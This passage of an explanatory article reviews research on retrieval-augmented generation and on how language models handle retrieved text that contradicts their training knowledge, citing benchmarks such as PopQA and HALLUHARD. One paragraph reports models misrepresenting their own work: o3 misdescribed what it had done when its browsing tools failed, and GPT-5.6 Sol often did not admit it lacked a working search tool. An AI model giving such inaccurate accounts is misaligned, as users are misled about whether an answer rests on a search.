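# Does retrieval reduce language-model hallucination when the retrieved or prompted text contradicts what the model learned in training?

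## What hallucination, retrieval and conflict with memory mean

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers say it hallucinates when it writes statements that are false or unsupported, which it does in the same assured tone as its true ones. The most common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection or the web and adds the results to the model's prompt before it answers. This clearly helps when the model did not learn an answer in training. The effect is less obvious when the model did learn one and the retrieved text contradicts it. The retrieved text should correct the model when it is right, but sometimes it is wrong and the model would have done better without it.

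### Facts in the weights

In pretraining, a developer has the model predict each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. A fact repeated many times in the text often becomes a strong tendency to complete certain sentences in a certain way, rather than an entry in a table. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on a small scale in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* with BART, a model with 400 million weights. Given no documents and a sentence about Hemingway that stopped after "The Sun", BART completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

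A model's memory, or parametric knowledge, is what it can answer from its weights alone. Researchers measure it by asking the model questions with no documents attached, and the resulting accuracy is called the closed-book baseline.

A model's memory comes from training text collected up to a cutoff date, and its weights stay fixed after training while facts such as presidents and prices change. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), describes three ways to handle this. Developers can train the model further on new text, which is expensive and tends to erase older knowledge. They can edit single facts in the weights, which can leave the model inconsistent with itself. Or they can use retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. With retrieval, the outdated answer is still in the weights when the model receives a new document, which is why Xu and colleagues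 regard conflict as unavoidable in RAG.

### Why a model answers when it does not know

Ideally, a model would reply "I don't know" whenever its weights held no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

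They trace this partly to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it, and many people's birthdays turn up once in a whole corpus (in an obituary, say) or never. The share of facts that turn up exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next question will concern a fact that never turned up, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For arbitrary facts of this sort, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate of a freshly pretrained model satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

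$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, and |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms add up to about one percentage point. So if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give a false date for at least roughly 19% of birthday questions, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

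Later training teaches the model to decline to answer to some extent, but developers mostly score their models on tests that penalize this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing, so a model tuned for high scores will guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, and the same guess loses 6 points on average.

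*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a scale for rating how reliable a model seems to its users, lists two other accounts of hallucination. One is that human raters, whose preferences shape the later stages of training, like answers that agree with them. The other is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, because a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Much of this disagreement is probably about what counts as a hallucination. If any mismatch with the truth counts, a refusal presumably does too, whereas Kalai and colleagues don't treat a refusal as an error.

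Their point about scoring also applies to retrieval. They accept that search reduces hallucination, but scoring still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to turn up a convincing answer.

### Retrieval step by step

Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG under that name, and their system shows the parts clearly.

1. **Index.** They cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turned every passage z into a vector d(z), a list of numbers that serves as its address in the search.
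2. **Search.** A second encoder turned the question x into a vector q(x). The retriever scored passages by the product d(z)·q(x) and kept the k best, 5 or 10 in training. Exponentiating the scores and scaling them to add up to one gives each passage a weight, p_η(z|x).
3. **Insert.** The system joined each of these passages to the question.
4. **Generate.** BART read the question with a passage and produced an answer y, token by token.

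BART reads the passages separately, so the system has to combine k sets of probabilities into one. It does so with a weighted sum:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

N is now the number of tokens in the answer. The product is the probability that BART, with weights θ, writes the whole answer after reading passage z. It multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and BART would write "1926" with probability 0.9 after the first passage and 0.1 after the second. The probability of "1926" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

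The model's memory is stored in its weights, θ. The formula allows BART to contradict the passage, because the passage is only one input to weights that already make some answers more likely than others. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues also built a variant that can draw on a different passage for each token. When it wrote about Hemingway, a passage that named one of his novels strongly influenced the first token of the title but had much less influence on the rest, which BART could complete from memory.

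Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and BART together to make known right answers more probable, without marking which passage to use. The index stayed fixed during training, and anyone can replace it afterwards. They tested replacing it with questions about 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the index from the matching year, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 index it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 index only 4% of the 2018 leaders. Its answers therefore depended mostly on the documents. This was a favourable test, though, because training had taught this particular model to answer from passages.

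Current web-search tools keep the basic design of the 2020 system but change much of the rest. The 2020 system searched for every question. In Anthropic's tool, according to *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, the model determines when to search, can search repeatedly within one request, and cites its sources at the end. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a similar tool, with which reasoning models can also open pages, look for text within them, and refine their searches as they read.

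In their basic form, these tools also don't sum over passages. They put the search results together into the context, which is all the text the model has for one answer (the question, instructions and documents). The model then produces one answer from p(y | x, z₁, …, z_k). No separate retriever weight multiplies each page's contribution, so any weighing of one page against another happens inside the model.

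A model's choice of when to search affects whether retrieved text can contradict its memory. Anthropic says Claude searches for current or changing information and answers questions about established facts directly. OpenAI gives a question about events after the training cutoff as a typical trigger for a search. Developers can change this behaviour with instructions, and the default saves time and money. But a long-standing misconception looks like an established fact, so the model may repeat it without searching for a document that would correct it.

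### True, or only supported

Suppose someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the search returns a page that says it does. The evidence suggests it doesn't. *Knuckle cracking and hand osteoarthritis* (2011) compared 135 people who had osteoarthritis of the hand with 80 who did not, and habitual cracking did not appear to be a risk factor, however long or often people had done it. *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), an evidence review for family doctors, also concludes that it does not.

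An answer is factual if it is true, and faithful if the supplied documents support it, even if it is false. A model that replies "yes" is therefore faithful but not factual, and the reverse is true if it replies "no". Someone who asks about their joints wants a factual answer, while someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants a faithful one, even if the contract contains a mistake.

The word "hallucination" is used for both kinds of failure. Kalai and colleagues distinguish extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is a model counting two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of contradictory information in language data, applies the word to departures from real-world facts and from the given input. By that definition,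 both one-word answers about knuckles are hallucinations. A longer answer can avoid both kinds by reporting what the page says and adding that the studies found otherwise.

Factuality has to be checked against something. Lewis and colleagues called a statement factual if trusted external sources could corroborate it. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which failure the researchers counted. Researchers also disagree about how to measure hallucination.

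### Four cases

With one document and one remembered answer, there are four combinations.

| Document | Memory | What retrieval can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Little. The answer was already right, though the document can give the reader a source to check. |
| Right | Wrong | It can correct the answer. If the model keeps its wrong remembered answer, the failure is prior bias. |
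| Wrong | Right | It can only do harm. If the model follows the document, the failure is context bias. |
| Wrong | Wrong | It can replace one false answer with another, or lend the old one a citation. Abstention would be better than either. |

If the model learned nothing about the question in training, its closed-book answer is a guess. That case belongs with the wrong memories in this table, although the document then has little to override. The knuckle page is a wrong document, and it can do damage only if the model would have answered "no" without it.

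Xu and colleagues trace the conflicts to two causes. When the world has changed since the training cutoff, they take the up-to-date document to be correct and the model's memory to be wrong. When someone has put misinformation on the web or into the conversation, the document is wrong, which is a particular danger for facts that do not change with time. They criticize existing remedies for having opposite aims because researchers design each for only one cause. A model that always followed its documents would correct outdated memories but repeat misinformation, while one that always relied on its memory would resist misinformation but give outdated answers.

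Both situations can present the model with the same conflict, in which the text gives one answer and the model's weights favour another. Telling them apart requires further information, such as a date on the page, a source with a known track record, or other documents.

### Three kinds of conflict

A conflict of this sort is a disagreement between sources of information, while a hallucination is a fault in the model's output. *Conflicts in Texts* also draws this distinction. A conflict need not lead to a hallucination, since the model may still give the right answer. Xu and colleagues sort conflicts into three kinds. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), which presents a test of how AI agents handle contradictory instructions and records, uses the same division.

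- **Context–memory conflict** is a disagreement between the context and what the model learned in training. Xu and colleagues found it the most studied of the three.
- **Inter-context conflict** is a disagreement among the documents themselves, as when a search returns last year's price list along with this year's, or a false report next to an accurate one.
- **Intra-memory conflict** is inconsistency within memory: the model gives different answers to the same question in different words. Xu and colleagues blame contradictory training text, the random element in how models pick their next token, and edits to the weights.

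One search can produce several of these conflicts at once. If it returns five pages about knuckle cracking and two repeat the myth that cracking causes arthritis, the pages contradict each other, and some contradict the model's memory whether the model learned the myth or the truth.

Intra-memory conflict also makes the other experiments harder to interpret. To show that a document displaced a remembered answer, researchers have to establish what the remembered answer was. If a model answers "no" to the knuckle question in one wording and "yes" in another, a single closed-book test records only the answer to the wording it used. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of the internal mechanics of intra-memory conflict, notes that researchers have paid it far less attention than context–memory conflict, where they can steer the model to some degree by adding text.

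## Comparisons of the same model with and without retrieval

The most direct way to test whether retrieval reduces hallucination is to ask a model the same questions with and without it and compare the error rates. In studies since at least 2021, retrieval has usually lowered the error rate, sometimes by more than half. The reduction is largest on obscure subjects, which the model remembers little about. On well-known subjects, retrieval helps less and also causes the model to get some questions wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory.

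### Conversations about unfamiliar topics

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, trained BART, the 400-million-weight model that Lewis and colleagues had used, on conversations in which one of the two speakers could look things up in Wikipedia. They trained one version to reply without documents and several others to retrieve Wikipedia passages before replying. Researchers from the same laboratory then read 100 replies from each version, on topics absent from the training conversations, and marked whether any part of each reply was factually wrong.

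BART made errors in 68.2% of its replies without retrieval and in 7.9% to 21.5% with it, depending on the design. In a conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval correctly gave his birth year as 1977 and described him as French.

The best design made errors in 7.9% of its replies when it read 5 passages and in 19.8% when it read 25. A second design's error rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%. With 100 replies per version, the first increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could easily be.

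Shuster and colleagues also trained the versions with retrieval to use what they retrieved, so this experiment changed more than whether the model had retrieval. On an automatic measure of how much relevant knowledge the replies contained, retrieval improved on plain BART by 70% for topics from the training conversations and by 85% for new ones. The choice of topics probably helped too, because a model as small as BART presumably knew little about most of the new topics and so had learned little that a passage could contradict.

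### Famous and obscure subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), retrieval caused GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly from memory. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as who directed a certain film or in what city a certain person was born, and measured each subject's fame by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. It tested ten models on these questions, first with no documents and then with one Wikipedia paragraph chosen by a standard search program.

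A subject's fame was a good predictor of whether a model could answer questions about it from memory. The strongest model, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, answered about 35% of all the questions correctly from memory, but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion weights did almost as well on those subjects, at 15%. The additional facts that larger models remembered were mostly about famous subjects. With a retrieved paragraph, a model with only 2.7 billion weights beat unaided GPT-3 on questions about obscure subjects. On questions about famous ones, GPT-3 did as well or better from memory alone.

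Over the whole set, retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 percentage points. The researchers also sorted the questions by whether GPT-3 was right each time, and noted how often the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer:

| Without retrieval | With retrieval | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
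| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

With a paragraph to read, GPT-3 gained 17 points from questions it had gotten wrong from memory and lost 10 from questions it had gotten right, for a net gain of 7 points. The loss amounts to 29% of the questions it could answer from memory.

Multiplying out the last two columns gives a rough idea of how much depended on the paragraph. Take the questions that GPT-3 got right from memory and for which the paragraph contained the answer. They make up 24% × 83% + 10% × 14%, or about 21% of the total, and GPT-3 stayed right on nearly all of them. The same sum for the other combinations gives its accuracy with retrieval in each case:

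| GPT-3 from memory | Paragraph contained the answer | Paragraph did not contain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | about 93% | about 32% |
| Wrong | about 74% | about 4% |

GPT-3 usually answered correctly when the paragraph it was given contained the answer, even if it had been wrong without the paragraph. When the answer was missing from the paragraph, GPT-3 no longer answered correctly on about two-thirds of the questions it had got right without it.

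That second result probably overstates context bias. A paragraph that lacks the right answer may be about something else rather than state a wrong answer, and GPT-3 may have been distracted by it or have tried to answer from it anyway. Some of the right answers were also lucky guesses. The researchers point out that models can often guess a nationality from a person's name, and that they tend to answer "red" to questions about colour. Retrieved text can presumably change a lucky guess more easily than a fact that the model learned well.

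The researchers recovered some of the losses by using retrieval only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background passage for the more popular subjects, and accuracy reached 46.5%, about 5 points higher than any single method used on all the questions. The threshold was easy to set because every PopQA question names a subject with a Wikipedia page. It's less clear what to use for an ordinary question.

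### Long answers with citations

Current models answer short factual questions very well when they can search. SimpleQA is a set of such questions, each with one indisputable answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with its GPT-5 models, reports that the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking got 55% of them right without the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can reach 95.1% with web search. About 3% of the questions are thought to be faulty, so there is little room for improvement.

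Fan and colleagues therefore made a harder test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To make sure the material could have been in the models' training data, Fan and colleagues used research papers published no later than 2023 and medical guidelines available before that year. Half of the papers were obscure, with 5 to 30 citations.

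In the first three fields, an automatic judge picks out individual claims, follows their citations and reads the sources in full, including PDFs. On a small sample, it agreed with human readers about 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if its cited source doesn't exist, is misdescribed or doesn't support it. In programming, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

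Fan and colleagues ran two models both ways, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. These are the hallucination rates:

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
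| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. The 30-point drop for Opus is about as large as the difference between the small GPT-5-nano (85.1%) and GPT-5.2-thinking when neither uses search.

There are two exceptions. Opus did slightly worse with search on coding, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on legal cases. I wouldn't

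 read much into either rise. A gap of three points between two sets of 600 coding responses could easily arise by chance. On legal cases, changing only how long GPT-5.2-thinking reasoned moved its rate between 25.7% and 33.5%, a far larger swing than the one that came with search. The safer reading is that search made no clear difference in these two cases. Why it helped Opus with law and GPT-5.2-thinking with code, and not the other way round, is hard to say.

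The medical questions show the largest improvement in the table, with search cutting Opus's hallucination rate by 56 points. GPT-5-mini wrote these exam-style questions from published guidelines. One asks about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, their mechanism and their typical targets. Nearly half of the claims GPT-5.2-thinking made with search still failed the check, which is a poor result for medical advice with citations.

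### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search fixes some kinds of failure better than others. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted faulty references separately from content that the cited source did not support:

| Model | Faulty reference | Unsupported content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
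| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Invented references nearly disappeared with search. On research questions, 29.6% of Opus's claims still failed. Faulty references accounted for 7.0% of claims, and the other 22.6%, about three-quarters of the failures, cited a real, correctly described source that did not support them. For GPT-5.2-thinking, that share of failures was nearly nine-tenths. One such claim cited the SimpleQA paper to say that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper stresses that its answers should not change over time.

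Part of the problem was that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly in that format, so the models may have cited papers they had barely seen. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this likely explains why Claude's content held up better. If so, some of Opus's advantage comes from citing pages it could read.

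These rates measure whether a cited source supports each statement, which is closer to faithfulness than to factuality. A true statement with an invented reference counts as a hallucination. Without search, a model has to produce references from memory, and it can get them wrong even when the science is right. Search could therefore have removed far fewer than half of Opus's false statements, even though the rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%.

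Conversations also put the model's own mistakes into its context. In the fields with citations, error rates rose from one turn to the next, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first turn reappeared later. In coding, the error rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

### The same prompts with browsing on and off

OpenAI ran a simpler comparison for GPT-5 that scored the truth of claims rather than the quality of citations. It gave five models the same requests for long factual answers, with and without a browsing tool. Some requests came from the LongFact benchmark and concerned broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. Others came from FActScore and asked for biographies of notable people. The model o3 then listed the claims in each answer and used the web to mark each one true, false or unsure.

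Without browsing, OpenAI found errors in 24.2% of the claims in o3's own biographies. With browsing, OpenAI found them in 5.7%. The table gives the error rate for each model without browsing, followed by the rate with it:

| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
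| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of dates and other details that a model may not have learned. It did little for broad concepts, where the models made few errors even without it, and o4-mini made slightly more errors with browsing. The PopQA result, from three years and several model generations earlier, was similar.

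The choice of model also mattered more than browsing. On all three sets of requests, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it. Better training can evidently provide some of the benefit of retrieval, at least on subjects the web covers well.

The judge in this test also had a browsing tool. If a false web page misled a model, the same page could mislead the judge, which would then count the error as a correct claim. The test may therefore miss some cases where retrieval did harm.

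Error rates from different tests are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing made errors in under 1% of its claims in each of five domains, including legal and regulatory questions. In Fan and colleagues' test, the same model with search hallucinated in 35.6% of its claims about legal cases. OpenAI used prompts like those people send to ChatGPT and looked for factual errors. Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and also counted any claim that its citation did not support as a hallucination.

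OpenAI's later reports on hallucination leave out the comparison with browsing off. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, adds fact-heavy prompts and difficult medical, legal and financial ones. In that update, the new GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant. These tests compare one model with another, so they can't show whether a model improved because of better searching or better memory.

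Two of OpenAI's system cards do report what models do when the search tool is broken. OpenAI found that when browsing tools were faulty, o3 misrepresented what it had done in 61% of cases, against 11% for gpt-5-thinking. A later test gave models a task that would normally require a search, but no working search tool. OpenAI reports that at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to admit that it had no working search tool. A user may then think an answer is based on a search when it came from the model's memory.

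### How an average gain can hide conflict

All of these comparisons mix questions for which the model had learned no answer with questions for which it had learned a false one. Retrieval can help with both, but only the second kind involves a conflict, so an average gain doesn't show how the model responds to conflicting text.

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions. In training, each learned the right answer to 40, a wrong answer to 10 and no answer to the other 50, on which its guesses are always wrong. Retrieval finds a correct document for 80% of the questions in each group and a false one for the rest. Model A uses the document only when it learned no answer in training. Model B always follows the document.

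| What the model remembers | Questions | Right without retrieval | A, with retrieval | B, with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | 40 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A wrong answer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

Retrieval raises the accuracy of both models from 40% to 80%. But A never corrects a false memory, while B corrects most of its false memories and replaces eight right answers with wrong ones from false documents. The two models look equally good on average accuracy, even though they behave in opposite ways when a document contradicts them.

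The PopQA results partly separate these cases because they pair each question's answers with and without retrieval. GPT-3 got some questions wrong with retrieval that it had answered correctly without it. The results don't show how many of the wrong answers that retrieval corrected were false memories and how many were guesses.

The test by Fan and colleagues allows even less matching. The simulated user bases its follow-up questions on the conversation so far, so after the first turn the model with search and the model without it are usually answering different questions. Long answers in general are also hard to match, since a model that has read a web page will make different claims from one that hasn't.

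Fan and colleagues also left the search tools on their default settings, which let the model answer without searching. The results with search therefore include any errors it made without searching, even though retrieval could not have affected those answers.

A model can also partly remember something. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure and some invented. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and guess at the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure items leave just enough trace in training for the models to guess. A document that corrects such a guess has a much weaker memory to override than one that contradicts a fact the model has seen thousands of times.

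Researchers who want to test how a model handles a real conflict need to know what it learned in training and then choose the document's contents themselves.

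## Experiments on whether a model gives up its remembered answer for the document's

Since at least 2021, researchers have tested models with passages that contradict their remembered answers. In the early experiments, models often repeated the remembered answer anyway. By 2023, newer models mostly switched to the passage's answer. Much of the difference in results came from how researchers made the passages. When the document is real and correct, recent models seldom keep a wrong remembered answer, though they do so more often if something else in the prompt supports that answer.

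### Changing one name

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers. They replaced every mention of the answer in a passage with a different answer of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

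The model was T5, which they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. One version learned from Natural Questions, the set that Lewis and colleagues had used, and another from NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They then calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

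p_o is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. If it gives the original 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. The ratio excludes the "something else" answers, which were common. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and the NewsQA version did so in up to 75%.

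The ratio depended heavily on what T5 had seen in training. In one comparison, it was 27% on new questions whose answers were also answers to training questions, but only 1.5% on other new questions. So T5 was mostly repeating answers from its question-answering training, a narrower kind of memory than general knowledge from pretraining. The ratio was also higher when the training passages had often lacked the answer, presumably because T5 had learned that passages were not much help. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion.

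T5 usually read one passage at a time. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports tests of a model that read many. The model still showed 2–15% memorization when every passage was altered, and it leaned towards the original answer when only some were.

All of these altered passages were false, but Longpre and colleagues still counted the substitute as the right answer because they wanted a system whose answers change when its documents do. The ratio therefore measures how often a model gives its remembered answer instead of the document's, even when a sensible reader would also reject the document's claim, such as a war with Taiwan in 1917.

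### Writing a whole new passage

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that swapping names made the passages too incoherent to be convincing. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and prepared the conflicts in four steps.

1. They asked each model a question with no documents and had it write a passage in support of its answer.
2. They chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage for it from scratch.
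3. They used an automatic check to discard pairs in which either passage failed to support its answer.
4. They gave the model its own passage and discarded the question if its answer changed, since that memory was evidently not firm.

The models then chose between the remembered answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain".

Like T5, the models tended to keep their remembered answers when given passages with swapped names. One such passage called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument in the same sentence, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The same models mostly switched to the passage's answer when given the newly written passages. One of these called Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cited the French government's website. On PopQA, the set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, two such passages lowered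 the memorization ratio to 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

Since the models were the same in both tests, the passages must account for the change. This probably explains much, but not all, of the disagreement with Longpre and colleagues. T5 had also learned many of the answers during its question-answering training, and most of the swapped passages were fluent. Longpre and colleagues judged 84% of a sample fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models kept their answers more often after a name swap, and they suggest that larger models are more sensitive to incoherence. If so, larger models may have kept their answers more often in the 2021 tests by Longpre and colleagues partly because they read the passages better.

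Xie and colleagues also mixed passages for and against the remembered answer. These are the memorization ratios on PopQA:

| Passages for memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

They call this a strong confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4, which chose the remembered answer about two-thirds of the time with one passage on each side, and half the time when passages against that answer outnumbered those for it two to one. It fits ChatGPT less well. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT chose the contrary answer slightly more often, and one would expect its rate of choosing the remembered answer to rise somewhat from 3.7% once a passage supports each answer.

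The order of the passages mattered too. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came second, so much of its apparent reliance on memory was a tendency to follow the last passage. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed with the order, but it rose with the subject's popularity, reaching about 80% for the most popular subjects, which presumably appeared most often in its training data.

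A high ratio isn't necessarily a fault, because when one passage supports each answer, a model can reasonably use a correct memory to choose between them. ChatGPT's remembered answers on PopQA were right about half the time, and Xie and colleagues kept both the right and wrong ones. To measure prior bias, researchers need cases in which the memory is wrong and the document is right.

### Real documents and wrong memories

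In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models give up a wrong remembered answer when a real document contradicts it. They first asked open models six sets of questions without documents and discarded every question the model got right. They also discarded questions where the wrong answer did not contradict the document, such as when it was only too broad. Then they asked the remaining questions again, each with a real passage that contained the right answer. In one case the remembered answer was that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and the passage gave cholera.

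Averaged over the six sets, two of the models did as follows:

| Model | Kept the wrong answer | Changed to the right answer | Changed to another wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 1.6% | 77.0% | 21.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.2% | 77.4% | 20.6% |

The three main models kept between 0.1% and 6.2% of their wrong answers, depending on the questions. *ClashEval*, another 2024 test, also found low rates of prior bias.

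The 21% in the last column is overstated. Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of Mixtral's supposed errors on Natural Questions and found that 42 were in the wrong format and another 23 were correct. Scoring can also overstate how often a model keeps a wrong answer after reading the document. When they required an exact match with the listed answer and skipped their filtering, Llama2-7B appeared to do so in 2.1–9.2% of cases, instead of 0.4–3.4%. Exact matching marks "three" as wrong when the listed answer is "3", so a model that repeats "three" after reading the document is counted as keeping a wrong answer.

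In most of the real failures, the model's wrong remembered answer also appeared somewhere in the passage. For example, one question asked for the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, but the model kept its remembered answer, Beyoncé. Llama2-7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong remembered answer when that answer appeared in the passage, and Mixtral was 2 to 10 points more likely.

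Kortukov and colleagues then added the model's wrong answer themselves, after the passage and under the words "Unrelated text". With this addition, Llama2-7B kept 12.5% of its wrong answers on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%. Averaged over the six datasets, the increase was 7.9 percentage points for Llama2-7B and 4.8 for Llama2-70B, which is ten times larger.

Kortukov and colleagues take this as evidence that memory interferes with reading. Some of the effect may be distraction, since a model that reads poorly can copy any nearby name. When the researchers blanked out the remembered answer in the original passages, the models gave that answer less often but mostly switched to a different wrong one, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also suspect that limited reading ability was part of the problem.

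The test was easy in two ways. Every passage contained the right answer, which real searches don't guarantee. And many of the wrong answers from memory, such as malaria for Tesla's illness, were probably guesses rather than facts that had been true for decades and appeared often in the training text.

### Facts that changed

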